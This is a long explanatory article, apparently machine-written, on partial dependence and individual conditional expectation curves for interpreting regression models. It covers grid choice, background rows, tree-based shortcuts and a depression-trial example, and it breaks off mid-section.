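# Varying one input of a trained regression model while the others are held fixed

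## What it means to vary one input and hold the rest fixed

A regression model predicts a number from several inputs. For example, it might predict the price of a house from its size, age and location, or a patient's symptom score from age, income and treatment. Statisticians call each input a feature, and each recorded case (one house, one patient) a row. Training adjusts the model until its predictions are close to the known outcomes in the training rows. The trained model is a function f that takes one value for each feature and returns a prediction.

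With a linear model, an analyst can read a feature's effect off its coefficient, but this doesn't work for more flexible models. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues point out in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) that a large weight inside a neural network may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the network. Analysts therefore often ignore the model's internals and instead change one feature, hold the others fixed, and record how the prediction changes.

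The experiment requires only a model that returns predictions on request. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) notes that partial dependence, one of the two main tools below, can be calculated for any kind of model because it uses only the model's predictions at chosen points. But the model also returns predictions for combinations of input values that nobody has ever observed, and nothing in a prediction itself distinguishes these cases from the rest.

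### Curves for single rows, and their average

Pick one feature to vary, the feature of interest, and write v for its value. For row i, collect the values of all the other features in a list $c_i$. The individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve of row i is the prediction for that row as v changes and $c_i$ stays the same:

$$\text{ICE}_i(v) = f(v, c_i)$$

The name comes from statistics: a regression model that minimises squared error approximates the expected outcome given the features. Partial dependence (PD) is the average of the ICE curves over N rows:

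$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(v, c_i)$$

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes the calculation as an operation on the data table. To get one point of the PD curve, an analyst sets the feature of interest to v in every row, predicts for every row, and averages the predictions. Repeating these steps with the next v gives the next point. The analyst has to choose the values of v to try, known as the grid, and the background rows that supply the $c_i$. The bicycle-rental case below covers both choices.

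Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced partial dependence as one of several tools for interpreting gradient boosting, a method that builds its prediction from a long sequence of decision trees. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced ICE curves, which show one curve per row instead of the average. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists partial dependence plots among the most popular techniques for interpreting models.

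### A model with two features and three rows

Suppose the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \cdot x_2$ and the data has three rows, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). To vary $x_1$ over the grid 1, 2, 3, we set it to each grid value in every row while holding that row's $x_2$ fixed. The predictions are **1**, 2, 3 for row (1, 1); 2, **4**, 6 for row (2, 2); and 3, 6, **9** for row (3, 3). Bold type marks the predictions at combinations that occur in the data.

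| Row that supplies $x_2$ | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_1 = 3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | **4** | 6 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 | **9** |
| Average (PD) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The three ICE curves have slopes of 1, 2 and 3. Raising $x_1$ by one unit adds $x_2$ to the prediction, so the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other, which is called an interaction. The PD curve has slope 2, the mean of $x_2$, and matches only the curve for the middle row. All three curves rise here, but in other data some may rise while others fall, and the average is then far more misleading.

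A model without interactions is additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions of single features. The features held fixed only add a constant to each ICE curve, so the curves are parallel and the PD curve has the same shape. For example, Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the PD curve and every ICE curve are straight lines whose slope is the feature's coefficient. Because the curves of an additive model are parallel, averaging them loses only the differences in level between rows. According to Goldstein and colleagues, Friedman originally advised that the average is a useful summary if the effect of the chosen feature does not depend too strongly on the others.

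The example also separates two ways of averaging over the other features. The PD curve combines each value of $x_1$ with all three values of $x_2$, in the proportions in which they occur over the whole data set. Those proportions are the marginal distribution of $x_2$. The alternative is to use only the values of $x_2$ that occur together with the given $x_1$, which is the conditional distribution. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, sets the two averages side by side, with p for the probability density:

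$$\text{marginal: } \int p(x_2)\, f(x_1, x_2)\, dx_2 \qquad \text{conditional: } \int p(x_2 \mid x_1)\, f(x_1, x_2)\, dx_2$$

Partial dependence (PD) averages predictions over the marginal distribution of the other inputs. A marginal plot, or M plot, uses their conditional distribution given $x_1$, despite its name. In the three-row data, $x_2$ equals $x_1$ in every row, so the M plot runs through 1, 4 and 9. It rises by 8 across the grid, while the PD curve rises by 4. The extra rise comes from $x_2$, which increases with $x_1$ in the data. An M plot therefore does not hold the other inputs fixed, and it mixes the effect of $x_1$ with the effects of the inputs that vary with it.

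PD avoids the mixing, but at the price of odd inputs. A textbook chapter, *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, gives the case of a model that predicts walking speed from height and weight. To compute PD at a height of 2 metres, the analyst gives that height to everyone in the data, including people who weigh less than 50 kilograms. (Accumulated local effects, or ALE, a third kind of curve and the subject of a later case, average small changes in the prediction among similar rows instead.)

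### Why the data rarely contain the comparison

A slice is a set of rows in the data that agree on every feature but one. Comparing the outcomes along a slice would be simpler than using the model, and it would show directly what goes with a change in that feature. The three-row data contain no slice, because no two rows share a value of $x_2$. Six of the nine points in the table come from the formula alone.

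How much rests on the formula becomes clear on swapping it for another. The functions $x_1 \cdot x_2$, $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ and $x_2^2$ all return exactly 1, 4 and 9 on the three rows, so no measure of accuracy on those rows can tell them apart. Their ICE curves for $x_1$ have little in common:

- Under $x_1 \cdot x_2$ they are straight lines that fan out.
- Under $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$, an additive model, they are parallel and bend upwards: 1, 2.5, 5 for the first row, 2.5, 4, 6.5 for the second and 5, 6.5, 9 for the third.
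- Under $x_2^2$ they are flat, because $x_1$ plays no part.

More data of the same kind would not distinguish the three functions, since they agree wherever $x_1$ equals $x_2$. Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but a weaker version of the problem is common. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* warns that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions absent from the true relationship. When features are strongly correlated, a training algorithm can reproduce an additive effect of one feature almost as well with an interaction among several.

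Goldstein and colleagues observe that each ICE curve passes through one point from the training data, the row's own, and they call the rest of the curve extrapolation. This seems too broad, because a combination that nobody recorded may still lie among many similar rows, where the training data constrain the prediction well. Concern about extrapolation is better reserved for off-data points, meaning combinations in regions with few or no training rows. In an extreme example from Hooker and Mentch, overwriting pregnancy status in data that also record gender produces pregnant men.

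Exact slices quickly become scarce as features are added. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 combinations, and a single finely measured feature such as income can make every row unique. Labour economists face this problem when they try to compare the wages of women and men who are alike in everything else. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2025), in *Labor market sorting and the gender pay gap revisited*, looked for such matches among 1,132,042 private-sector employees in Switzerland, 491,007 of them women. When they matched on management level, education and age, every woman had at least one comparable man. When they matched on the ten features most important for explaining men's wages, 55% of women had none. When they matched on all the recorded features, 89% had none.

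Women and men sort strongly into different jobs, which makes matches rarer here than they would be for a feature unrelated to the others. But gender takes only two values in these data, so a slice needs just one woman and one man. A curve over age or temperature would need a match at every point of the grid, and few analysts have a million rows to search.

The method used to handle missing comparisons also affects the estimate. A standard wage regression extends its assumed formula to groups where women have no male counterparts, so its results for those groups are correct only if the formula holds there. Strittmatter and Wunsch tried alternatives, including more flexible methods and restricting the sample to people with a match. Their estimates of the pay gap not explained by measured characteristics were up to 50% lower than under the standard approach. Part of the drop reflects a change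 in who remains in the sample, but it is still large given that the data set and list of features were the same. An ICE curve also depends on the fitted formula where there are no data.

### Questions about the model and questions about the world

The problem with invented inputs depends on whether the analyst wants to know how the model behaves or to use the model to learn how the world behaves. The model's own behavior might matter because, for example, a bank is about to use it to decide on loans. Freiesleben and colleagues call studying the model's behavior model audit and using the model to learn about the world scientific inference, and they attribute much of the disagreement over interpretation methods to confusing the two.

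For an audit, a prediction at an impossible input is still a fact about the model. The nine numbers in the table above are exactly what $x_1 \cdot x_2$ returns, but the six unobserved ones are guesses when used to describe the world. Similarly, the PD formula gives an exact result for a given model and set of rows. That result becomes an estimate when the analyst uses the fitted model in place of the true relationship, or the rows in place of a wider population.

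*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear model trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Because the model does not use body mass index, varying it while holding the other inputs fixed gives a flat line for every person. That line describes the model correctly, but it would be a poor reason to conclude that body mass index has nothing to do with mortality. If the predictions are instead averaged over the conditional distribution of the other inputs given body mass index, the line may not be flat, because people with a high body mass index tend to have larger waists, and the model uses waist circumference.

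Shapley values divide the credit for a single prediction among the features and, like the curves above, have a marginal and a conditional version. Chen and colleagues compared the two versions in two tests. In the first, which used data from a lending site, they reset hypothetical loan applicants' highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from the marginal version. In the second, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional version found more of the 40. Each test used a single data set and linear models, and the advantage in the gene test came partly from a training method that keeps one gene from a correlated group and drops the others. The pattern still makes sense, because an applicant who wants a different decision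 has to change something the model uses, while a biologist wants to find the genes that affect the response, whether or not the model uses them.

Freiesleben and colleagues use data from Portuguese schools to answer a question of the second kind: what mathematics grade should one expect of a student with a given grade in Portuguese? The question concerns students as they are, with all the other differences that accompany a high or low grade, so the right tool is the conditional average, which an M plot shows. PD would instead give the mean prediction after assigning the same Portuguese grade to everyone. Freiesleben and colleagues find the relationship well determined for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 on a 20-point scale. Outside that range, the confidence bands widen and the true value may lie far from the curve.

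A school can't use either average alone to predict how mathematics grades would change if it improved its teaching of Portuguese. Freiesleben and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, their approach reveals only associations. PD resembles an experiment in that the analyst changes a feature and observes the result, but this happens only within the model. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes the relationship as causal for the model, "but not necessarily for the real world".

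## Hourly bicycle rentals: computing the curve and choosing the sample points

Hourly bicycle rentals are convenient for trying out different grids and background rows because the data set is small and most readers have some idea of when people ride. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation Plots* is a worked example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a free Python library for machine learning. Its models predict the number of rentals in an hour from eleven features: season, month, hour, weekday, holiday, working day, weather category, temperature, felt temperature, humidity and wind speed.

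To save time, the scikit-learn developers keep only every fifth row. They train two models on the 1,729 remaining rows from the first year and test them on the 1,747 from the second. One is a neural network with two hidden layers of 30 and 15 units, and the other is a gradient boosting model with 50 trees. Test R², the share of the variation in rentals that the predictions account for, is 0.61 for the network and 0.62 for the gradient boosting model. The developers recommend checking accuracy before plotting, since explaining a model that predicts badly is of little use. People rented more bicycles in the second year, so models trained on the first year probably predict too few, and the heights of the curves below reflect first-year demand.

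### Computing the curve

To compute PD for temperature, the analyst sets the temperature in all N background rows to the first of K grid values, leaves the other ten columns unchanged, and averages the N predictions, then repeats this for each remaining grid value. This brute-force calculation takes K × N predictions per feature. The bicycle example uses 20 grid values and 1,729 rows, so temperature takes 34,580 predictions. With the library's default of 100 grid values, it would take 172,900. The ICE curves require no extra predictions because they use the same ones that are averaged for PD. The calculation is fast on data this small, and curves for six features took 0.6 seconds with the network and 1.1 seconds with the trees.

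Both models' PD curves rise with temperature and fall with humidity and wind speed. The network's curves are much smoother than the trees', which move in steps because a tree's prediction changes only where the temperature crosses one of its split points. The two models are about equally accurate, so the test data don't favor either shape, and an analyst shouldn't read much into any single step. Among the categories, spring and rain have the lowest bars. The curve for the hour peaks around 7 am and 6 pm, close to the commuting peaks the developers had already seen in the raw averages for working days.

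Both models also receive the felt temperature, which the calculation for the temperature curve leaves at its recorded value. A row from a cold January night can therefore end up with a temperature of 30 °C and a felt temperature near freezing (a later case deals with such dependent features). The curve also omits the part of warm weather's effect that the model captures through other columns, such as the felt temperature, the month and the season.

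The developers then drew 50 ICE curves from the tree model. Some of the temperature curves are flat, while others turn down above 35 °C. Some of the humidity curves drop sharply above 80%. The curves aren't parallel, so the model must contain interactions. When the developers refit the trees without interactions, test R² fell from 0.62 to 0.38. The interaction between hour and working day is likely an important one, since commuters mostly ride on working days.

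### Choosing the grid

The simplest grid spaces its points equally between the lowest and highest value, which works badly for skewed features. Suppose ten rows have the values 1 through 9 and 100. Five equally spaced points fall at 1, 25.75, 50.5, 75.25 and 100, so only one lies among the nine small values and three lie in a gap without any data. A quantile grid puts the same share of rows between each pair of neighbouring points, which gives 1, 3.25, 5.5, 7.75 and 100. Its points are close together where there are many rows, but the plotted curve joins 7.75 to 100 with one straight line, whatever the model does in between. The two grids nearly coincide for a feature that is spread evenly over its range, but for incomes, prices or transaction amounts they can produce curves that look as if they came from different models.

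The library uses quantiles only to set the two ends of the grid, and spaces the points equally between them. The reference pages scikit-learn's *partial_dependence* and scikit-learn's *PartialDependenceDisplay* give these defaults for calculating and plotting:

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `grid_resolution` | 100 | Number of equally spaced grid values |
| `percentiles` | 5th and 95th | The two ends of the grid |
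| `custom_values` | none | The analyst's own list of grid values, which overrides the two settings above |
| `kind` | average | Whether to return PD, ICE curves or both |
| `subsample` (plots only) | 1,000 | How many ICE curves to draw |
| `method` | auto | Brute force (a prediction for every row at every grid value) or a shortcut for trees |

If a feature has fewer distinct values than the grid resolution, the grid consists of those values.

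Cutting off the lowest and highest 5% of values stops a few outliers from stretching the axis. It also hides the values found in a tenth of the rows, which may be the ones the analyst cares about. A rental company that wants to know what its model predicts for a heat wave has to set the percentiles to 0 and 100 or list the temperatures itself, which scikit-learn has allowed since version 1.7. Trimming also handles each feature separately, so it doesn't prevent summer temperatures from appearing in winter rows.

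These details still change between versions. scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) dates from June. The changelog for the next release, scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), was still in development in November and lists two relevant changes. First, the library now finds the ends of the grid by linear interpolation and ignores missing values. It used to sort missing values last, which could misplace the upper end. Second, in earlier versions the tree shortcut returned wrong PD values for several kinds of tree models when the feature of interest was categorical, so the new version uses brute force for such features. Anyone on an older version can select brute force by hand.

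The more abruptly a model's predictions change, the more grid points the curve needs. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) describes a model of television audiences with a spike between 11:30 and 13:00, which a grid at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 misses. In another of its examples, a fraud model has learned to associate fraud with leaving the salary field of a form at its default of 60,000. Even 1,000 equally spaced points might miss an effect at that single value. With the bicycle data, if the analyst treated the hour as a number and tried only 0, 6, 12 and 18, the curve would include the evening peak but miss the one at 7 am.

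The PD curve of a tree model is constant between neighbouring split points, so an analyst can avoid guessing at a grid by using every threshold at which the trees split on the feature. Wettenstein and colleagues call the result a full PDP. For the transaction amount in a large fraud data set, 66 thresholds reproduced the curve exactly, while 100 equally spaced points still blurred its jumps. Large models can have thousands of thresholds per feature, although scikit-learn's histogram-based boosting, the kind in the bicycle example, considers at most 255. A neural network like the one in the example has no such thresholds, so the practical test is to double the number of grid points and see whether the curve changes.

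For a categorical feature, the grid is the list of categories, so there is no spacing to choose. A bar chart is better than a line, which would suggest an order and values in between. Rare categories are still a problem. In the bicycle data, one row out of 3,476 has heavy rain, and the scikit-learn developers merged it with ordinary rain before training. If they had kept it separate, its bar would have been based on at most one hour of data but would have looked as reliable as the others.

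A plot should show where the data lie. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* uses a rug, a small mark on the axis for each row. The chapter's bicycle example predicts daily totals with a random forest, a model that averages many separately grown trees. Predicted rentals rise with temperature up to about 20 °C, level off, and drop slightly around 30 °C. They fall as the wind gets stronger, except between 25 and 35 km/h, where the curve is flat. Without the rug, a reader might conclude that stronger wind stops deterring cyclists at 25 km/h. The marks show that few days were that windy, so the model had little data to learn from in that range. Scikit-learn instead marks the deciles, which divide the rows into ten equal groups. This is less cluttered when there are many rows, but it shows less about the tails.

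### Choosing the fixed values

Analysts usually average the model's predictions over every available row (the case on accuracy discusses whether these should be training or held-out rows). Some instead use a random subsample, a single row, or an artificial row with each feature set to its mean. These choices can give very different curves, even for a tiny model.

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \cdot x_2^2$, and let $x_2$ be 0 in half of the rows and 2 in the other half. The mean of $x_2$ is 1, and $f(v, 1) = v$, so the curve at the mean has slope 1. Averaging the predictions gives

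$$\text{PD}(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v \cdot 0^2 + v \cdot 2^2\right) = 2v,$$

which has slope 2.

| Fixed values | Slope of the curve for $x_1$ |
| --- | --- |
| All rows, predictions averaged | 2 |
| One row with $x_2 = 0$ | 0 |
| One row with $x_2 = 2$ | 4 |
| $x_2$ at its mean of 1 | 1 |

The curve at the mean sets $x_2 = 1$, a value that no row has. The PD curve doesn't match any single row either, but it correctly shows that raising $x_1$ by one in every row would raise the mean prediction by 2. The two methods agree when the prediction is a linear function of the other features at every value of $x_1$. This held for $x_1 \cdot x_2$ in the earlier example, where setting $x_2$ to its mean of 2 gives slope 2, the same as the PD curve. Analysts use these curves mainly for flexible models, which seldom satisfy this condition.

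Some current software holds the other features at their means and still labels the result partial dependence. *Zero-Inflated Model Lab* (Rodriguez de Rivera Ortega, 2026) presents a web application that helps ecologists fit models to counts with many zeros, such as the number of minutes a fire overheats a tree. To draw its "partial dependence" plots, the application varies one numerical feature over its observed range, holds the other numerical features at their means, and fixes the categorical ones at a reference level.

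How much this matters depends on the model. The application's simplest model, a Poisson regression, makes the logarithm of the expected count a linear function of the features. The prediction is then a product with one factor per feature, so both methods give curves of the same shape but at different heights. In the simulated data of Rodriguez de Rivera Ortega, each percentage point of scorched crown adds 0.04 to the logarithm of the expected duration of heating. Suppose we want the curve for bark thickness, and half the trees have no scorch while half have 100%. Holding scorch at its mean of 50% multiplies the prediction by $e^{2} \approx 7.4$, while averaging the predictions multiplies it by $(1 + e^{4})/2 \approx 27.8$. The PD curve would therefore be 3.8 times as high as the curve at the mean. For the application's other plots, which show the probability of a zero, the shape can also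 differ.

Fixing an input at its reference level can mislead even more than fixing it at its mean. The bicycle models treat the hour as a category, so using a reference level means picking one hour. If that hour were midnight, the temperature curve would describe how warmth affects rentals at midnight, which probably interests few people. A curve at fixed values can still sensibly answer a question about a particular kind of case, but its label should state the values.

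Choosing one real row avoids the artificial combination of means and produces that row's ICE curve. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, describe a Google program that lets the user select a case from the data, edit its feature values on screen, and run the model again. In their main example, two models predict from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They pick a person on whom the models disagree and explore how capital gains affect each prediction. Fixing the other inputs at that person's values is right for a question about that person, but the results reveal little about anyone else.

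An analyst can also restrict the background rows to a subgroup. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* does this by species for a model that predicts a penguin's sex from its body measurements. A higher weight lowers the predicted probability of "female" for Adelie and Gentoo penguins but changes it little for Chinstraps. In the bicycle data, an obvious split would be between working days and weekends.

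### How many rows to sample

A random subsample reduces the cost in proportion, at the price of random error. With n sampled rows, the standard error of PD at one grid value is the spread of the predictions at that value divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Usually, though, the shape of the curve matters more than its height, and sampling affects the shape less. For row i, let

$$D_i = f(v', c_i) - f(v, c_i)$$

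be the change in the prediction between two grid values. The estimated rise in the PD curve is the average of the $D_i$, so its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Differences in level between rows cancel out, provided that the analyst uses the same rows at every grid value. In an additive model all the $D_i$ are equal, and a single row gives the exact shape.

Strong interactions require more rows. In the $x_1 \cdot x_2^2$ example, each row's slope is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2 across rows. The true PD slope is 2, and the standard error of its estimate is 0.28 with 50 rows, 0.2 with 100 and 0.06 with 1,000.

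Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, tested small samples on 96 public data sets. They trained boosted trees on each, split the models' predictions into effects of single features and of combinations of features, and measured the importance of each effect. Compared with using all the rows, a sample of 50 rows changed the importance of at least one effect by more than 30% in 18 data sets, and a sample of 100 did so in 9. So 100 rows were usually enough, but an analyst could not have told from the output when they were not. As a check, Liu and colleagues suggest computing the curves with 100 rows, repeating with 200, and comparing the results.

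The check can miss small groups. If 1% of the rows behave unusually, a random sample of 100 rows has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 200 has a 13% chance. When predictions are as quick to compute as in the bicycle example, there is no reason to use a sample instead of every row.

According to scikit-learn, its `subsample` setting limits only the number of ICE curves on the plot, and the average still uses the full data set. The bicycle example sets it to 50, so its ICE plots have 50 thin lines, but the PD curve averages all 1,729 rows.

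### Two features at once

The same calculation works for a pair of features, using a grid of every combination of their values. Software draws the resulting surface as a contour plot or, for categories, as a heatmap. The number of predictions grows quickly. A 20 by 20 grid has 400 points and requires 691,600 of them on the bicycle rows. Drawing this surface and the two single-feature curves took 7.5 seconds with the tree model. A plot of three features would be hard to read, so two is the practical limit.

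In the bicycle example, the surface for temperature and humidity shows an interaction that neither single-feature curve could show. Above 20 °C, humidity affects rentals in much the same way whatever the temperature. Below 20 °C, both features matter, and rentals rise steeply as the temperature approaches 20 °C in dry air but more gradually when humidity exceeds 70%.

Subtracting what an additive model would predict separates the interaction from the two single effects. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the average prediction is 5. Fixing the first feature raises it to 10, fixing the second lowers it to 3, and fixing both gives 12. Without an interaction, fixing both would give 5 + 5 − 2 = 8, so the interaction contributes the remaining 4. A two-feature surface averages over the other features, so it does not show interactions with a third feature, such as the hour.

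### Shortcuts for trees

Brute force treats the model as a black box, but for trees, software can compute the curve from the model's structure. Friedman's 2001 paper included a fast way to do this, and scikit-learn's user guide, *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, describes the library's version, called recursion. To find PD at a temperature v, the program starts at the top of the tree. At a split on temperature, it follows the branch that v belongs to. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the fraction of training rows that went that way. It then averages the values of the leaves it reaches, using these weights. Recursion runs no predictions on background rows, so its running time doesn't depend on how many there are.

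These fractions do not always match those the PD formula requires. Suppose that of ten hours, four are warm and light, one is warm and dark, one is cold and light, and four are cold and dark. A model predicts 100 rentals in daylight and none in the dark, regardless of temperature. Brute force gives a PD for temperature of 50 in both warm and cold hours, because half of the ten hours are light. If the model is a tree with a single split on daylight, recursion also gives 50.

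The same model can be written as a tree that splits on temperature first and on daylight in both branches, with identical predictions. For warm conditions, recursion follows the warm branch, where four of the five training hours were light, and returns 80. For cold conditions, it returns 20. The curve therefore shows a temperature effect of 60 rentals in a model whose predictions don't depend on temperature. Below a split on temperature, the fractions come from the conditional distribution of daylight given temperature, so here the shortcut produces the M plot. In other trees, it produces a mixture of the two averages that depends on the order of the splits.

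The problem also occurs in practice, although no sensible algorithm would grow that second tree from these ten rows, since daylight alone separates them perfectly. Liu and colleagues prove that Shapley values based on this shortcut can differ between two trees with identical predictions, and that they do not always approach the correct values even with unlimited data. In the test on 96 data sets, the shortcut changed the importance of at least one input by more than 30% in 33 of them, which is worse than sampling 50 rows. In census data on income, the exact calculation gave a slight positive interaction between prime working age and being a husband, and a near-zero or slightly negative interaction between prime working age and being a wife. The shortcut gave about zero for both.

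scikit-learn expects the two methods to be close in general and to disagree when features are correlated. Its default setting nevertheless uses recursion for the tree models that support it. An analyst who passes a special set of background rows to such a model may not notice that the program uses them only to build the grid. ICE curves always require brute force, so a plot of PD alone and a plot of PD with ICE curves can show different averages for the same model. Setting the method to brute force removes the discrepancy.

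Newer algorithms keep the exact PD formula and still exploit the trees. A tree assigns each row to one leaf j, with the prediction $w_j$. The PD curve for the feature of interest is then

$$\text{PD}(v) = \sum_j w_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \text{ fits leaf } j] \cdot s_j,$$

where the middle term is 1 if v satisfies the leaf's conditions on the feature of interest and 0 otherwise, and $s_j$ is the share of background rows whose other features satisfy the leaf's remaining conditions. The shares don't depend on v. FastPD, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, counts them once and looks them up for every grid value. In the second tree above, half of all ten hours satisfy "light", whatever their temperature, so the formula returns the correct 50 for warm and for cold.

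Because counting and lookup are separate steps, the running time grows with the sum of the numbers of grid values and background rows instead of their product. Liu and colleagues timed a harder task, computing PD for every combination of seven features, with the background rows also serving as the points to evaluate. Brute force took 217 seconds with 1,000 rows and 13,722 seconds with 8,000, about 63 times as long. FastPD finished the larger task in 1.26 seconds.

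Wettenstein and colleagues sped up the calculation further with WOODELF++, which translates each path through a tree into a logical formula. They compared it with FastPD and scikit-learn's brute-force method on a fraud data set with 472,432 rows and 397 features, using 100 trees of depth 6. The times below are for computing the curves of all features, or of all pairs of features, on an ordinary processor.

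| Task | Brute force | FastPD | WOODELF++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 grid values | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| 100 grid values | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| Every split threshold | 59.3 minutes | 98 seconds | 11.8 seconds |
| All pairs, 5 by 5 grid | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

With 100 grid values, brute force would need almost 19 billion predictions. FastPD and WOODELF++ take about as long for 100 grid values as for 5, so a coarse grid saves almost no time with them. WOODELF++ is roughly six times as fast as FastPD, but switching from brute force to either one gives a larger speedup. WOODELF++'s results agreed with scikit-learn's to within 0.00001 on the first 1,000 rows of the fraud data.

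Recursion took 3.3 seconds for the 5-value task on the fraud data, so the exact answer takes about eleven seconds longer. On small data, the older software can be faster than WOODELF++. For a diabetes data set with 353 training rows and 5 grid values, it took 0.25 seconds and WOODELF++ took 0.39.

These shortcuts don't speed up the neural network in the bicycle example, because they work only on tree models. Liu and colleagues mention training a tree model to imitate the network's predictions and computing the curves from that model. But the curves then include any errors the tree model makes in imitating the network, and this network runs quickly enough that brute force on all the rows is the better choice.

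## A depression trial: when the average hides opposite effects

In the bicycle example, averaging blurred the differences between ICE curves. If some curves rise while others fall, averaging can remove the effect altogether. Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data, for which they chose the formula themselves:

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2 \cdot \mathbf{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise}$$

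The term in bold is 1 if $X_3$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Goldstein and colleagues drew 1,000 rows and trained a gradient boosting model on them. The PD curve for $X_2$ is nearly flat, which suggests that $X_2$ hardly matters. But in the ICE plot, about half of the lines rise steeply and the other half fall steeply, forming a large X.

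### Why the slopes cancel

Suppose the model has learned the formula perfectly. If $X_3$ is negative, the last term vanishes and the slope for $X_2$ is −5. Otherwise the slope is −5 + 10 = +5. Let q be the share of background rows with $X_3 \ge 0$. Averaging the ICE curves gives

$$\text{PD}(v) = 0.2\,\bar{x}_1 + \big[(1-q)(-5) + q(5)\big]v = 0.2\,\bar{x}_1 + (10q - 5)\,v,$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ is the mean of $X_1$. At q = 0.5 the slope is zero, although $X_2$ has a strong effect in every row.

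The effects cancel exactly only if the rows are evenly split, which is rare in real data. With q = 0.6 the PD curve has a slope of 1, which may mislead more than a flat line. A reader would probably take it for a weak positive effect, but 40% of the rows have a strong negative effect and no row has a weak one.

The flat curve still describes the mean prediction correctly. The mistake is to conclude that $X_2$ is unimportant.

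The PD curve for $X_3$ is also flat. When $X_3$ crosses zero, each row's prediction changes by 10 times that row's $X_2$, and these changes average out because $X_2$ is negative as often as it is positive. So the two features that drive nearly all of the predictions have flat PD curves, and only $X_1$, which barely affects the predictions, has a curve with a visible slope.

### Two treatments with the same average result

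Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in a clinical trial that compared the antidepressant paroxetine with cognitive therapy. The outcome was each patient's score on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale after 15 weeks, with lower scores meaning fewer symptoms. They excluded the placebo group and trained a Bayesian tree model on the remaining 156 patients, using the treatment and 37 other features, such as age, income and earlier medication. The model's R² was about 0.40 on the training data, but it would probably be lower on new patients because 156 patients is a small sample for 38 features.

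Treatment has only two values, so each ICE curve is a straight line between two predictions, and a single number captures the effect for patient i:

$$D_i = f(\text{paroxetine}, c_i) - f(\text{therapy}, c_i)$$

The average of the $D_i$ is about zero, so the PD line is flat. The individual values run from about −3 to +3 points. The model generally predicts lower scores on therapy for married patients and lower scores on paroxetine for unmarried ones. (The later case on causal graphs discusses when such a difference counts as the effect of a treatment.)

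Goldstein and colleagues call this range highly clinically significant, which seems generous. DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues (2014) analysed the same trial in *The Personalized Advantage Index* and used 3 points as the threshold for a clinically significant difference. By that standard, only patients at the two ends of the range have a predicted difference large enough to guide the choice of treatment.

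DeRubeis and colleagues used linear regression on the 154 patients with final scores, 104 on paroxetine and 50 on therapy. They allowed the effect of treatment to depend on five features: marital status, employment, stressful life events, personality disorder and earlier antidepressant trials. For each patient, they trained the model on the other 153 and predicted that patient's score under both treatments. The predicted advantage of the better treatment averaged 4.2 points and was at least 3 points for 60% of the patients. Marital status matters in both analyses, but the size of the differences varies considerably between them.

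The trial had assigned treatments at random, so some patients happened to receive the treatment predicted to be better for them and others did not. DeRubeis and colleagues tested these predictions by comparing the two groups' actual outcomes. Among the 92 patients with a predicted advantage of at least 3 points, those who received the better-predicted treatment scored 3.58 points lower on average than those who did not (p = 0.006). Among all 154 patients, the difference was 1.78 points (p = 0.09).

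This is better evidence for opposite effects than an ICE plot, but it is probably too favourable. Researchers had chosen the five features for their interactions with treatment in this same sample, and leaving out one patient at a time doesn't correct for that choice. The predictions also missed the actual scores by 4.9 points on average, which is more than the average predicted advantage.

### Centred and derivative curves

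ICE curves often start at very different heights, which makes it hard to compare their shapes. A centred ICE curve removes the difference in height by subtracting the prediction at a reference value v*:

$$\text{cICE}_i(v) = f(v, c_i) - f(v^*, c_i)$$

Every curve is then zero at v*. Goldstein and colleagues recommend the lowest or highest observed value of the feature as v*, so that the height at the other end shows the total change. In the simulation, with v* = −1, the centred curves for $X_2$ end at −10 or +10. In the trial, with therapy as the reference, each line ends at $D_i$. But the data are often thin at the extremes, and any error in a row's prediction at v* shifts that row's whole centred curve.

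Centring helped with a random forest that predicts median home prices in areas around Boston. The PD curve for the age of the homes is nearly flat, perhaps declining slightly. The centred curves spread in both directions, with differences of up to about 14% of the price range. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by the average number of rooms. Predicted prices mostly rise with age in areas with larger homes and mostly fall in areas with smaller ones.

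A derivative ICE curve plots the slope of an ICE curve at each value:

$$\text{dICE}_i(v) = \frac{\partial f(v, c_i)}{\partial v}$$

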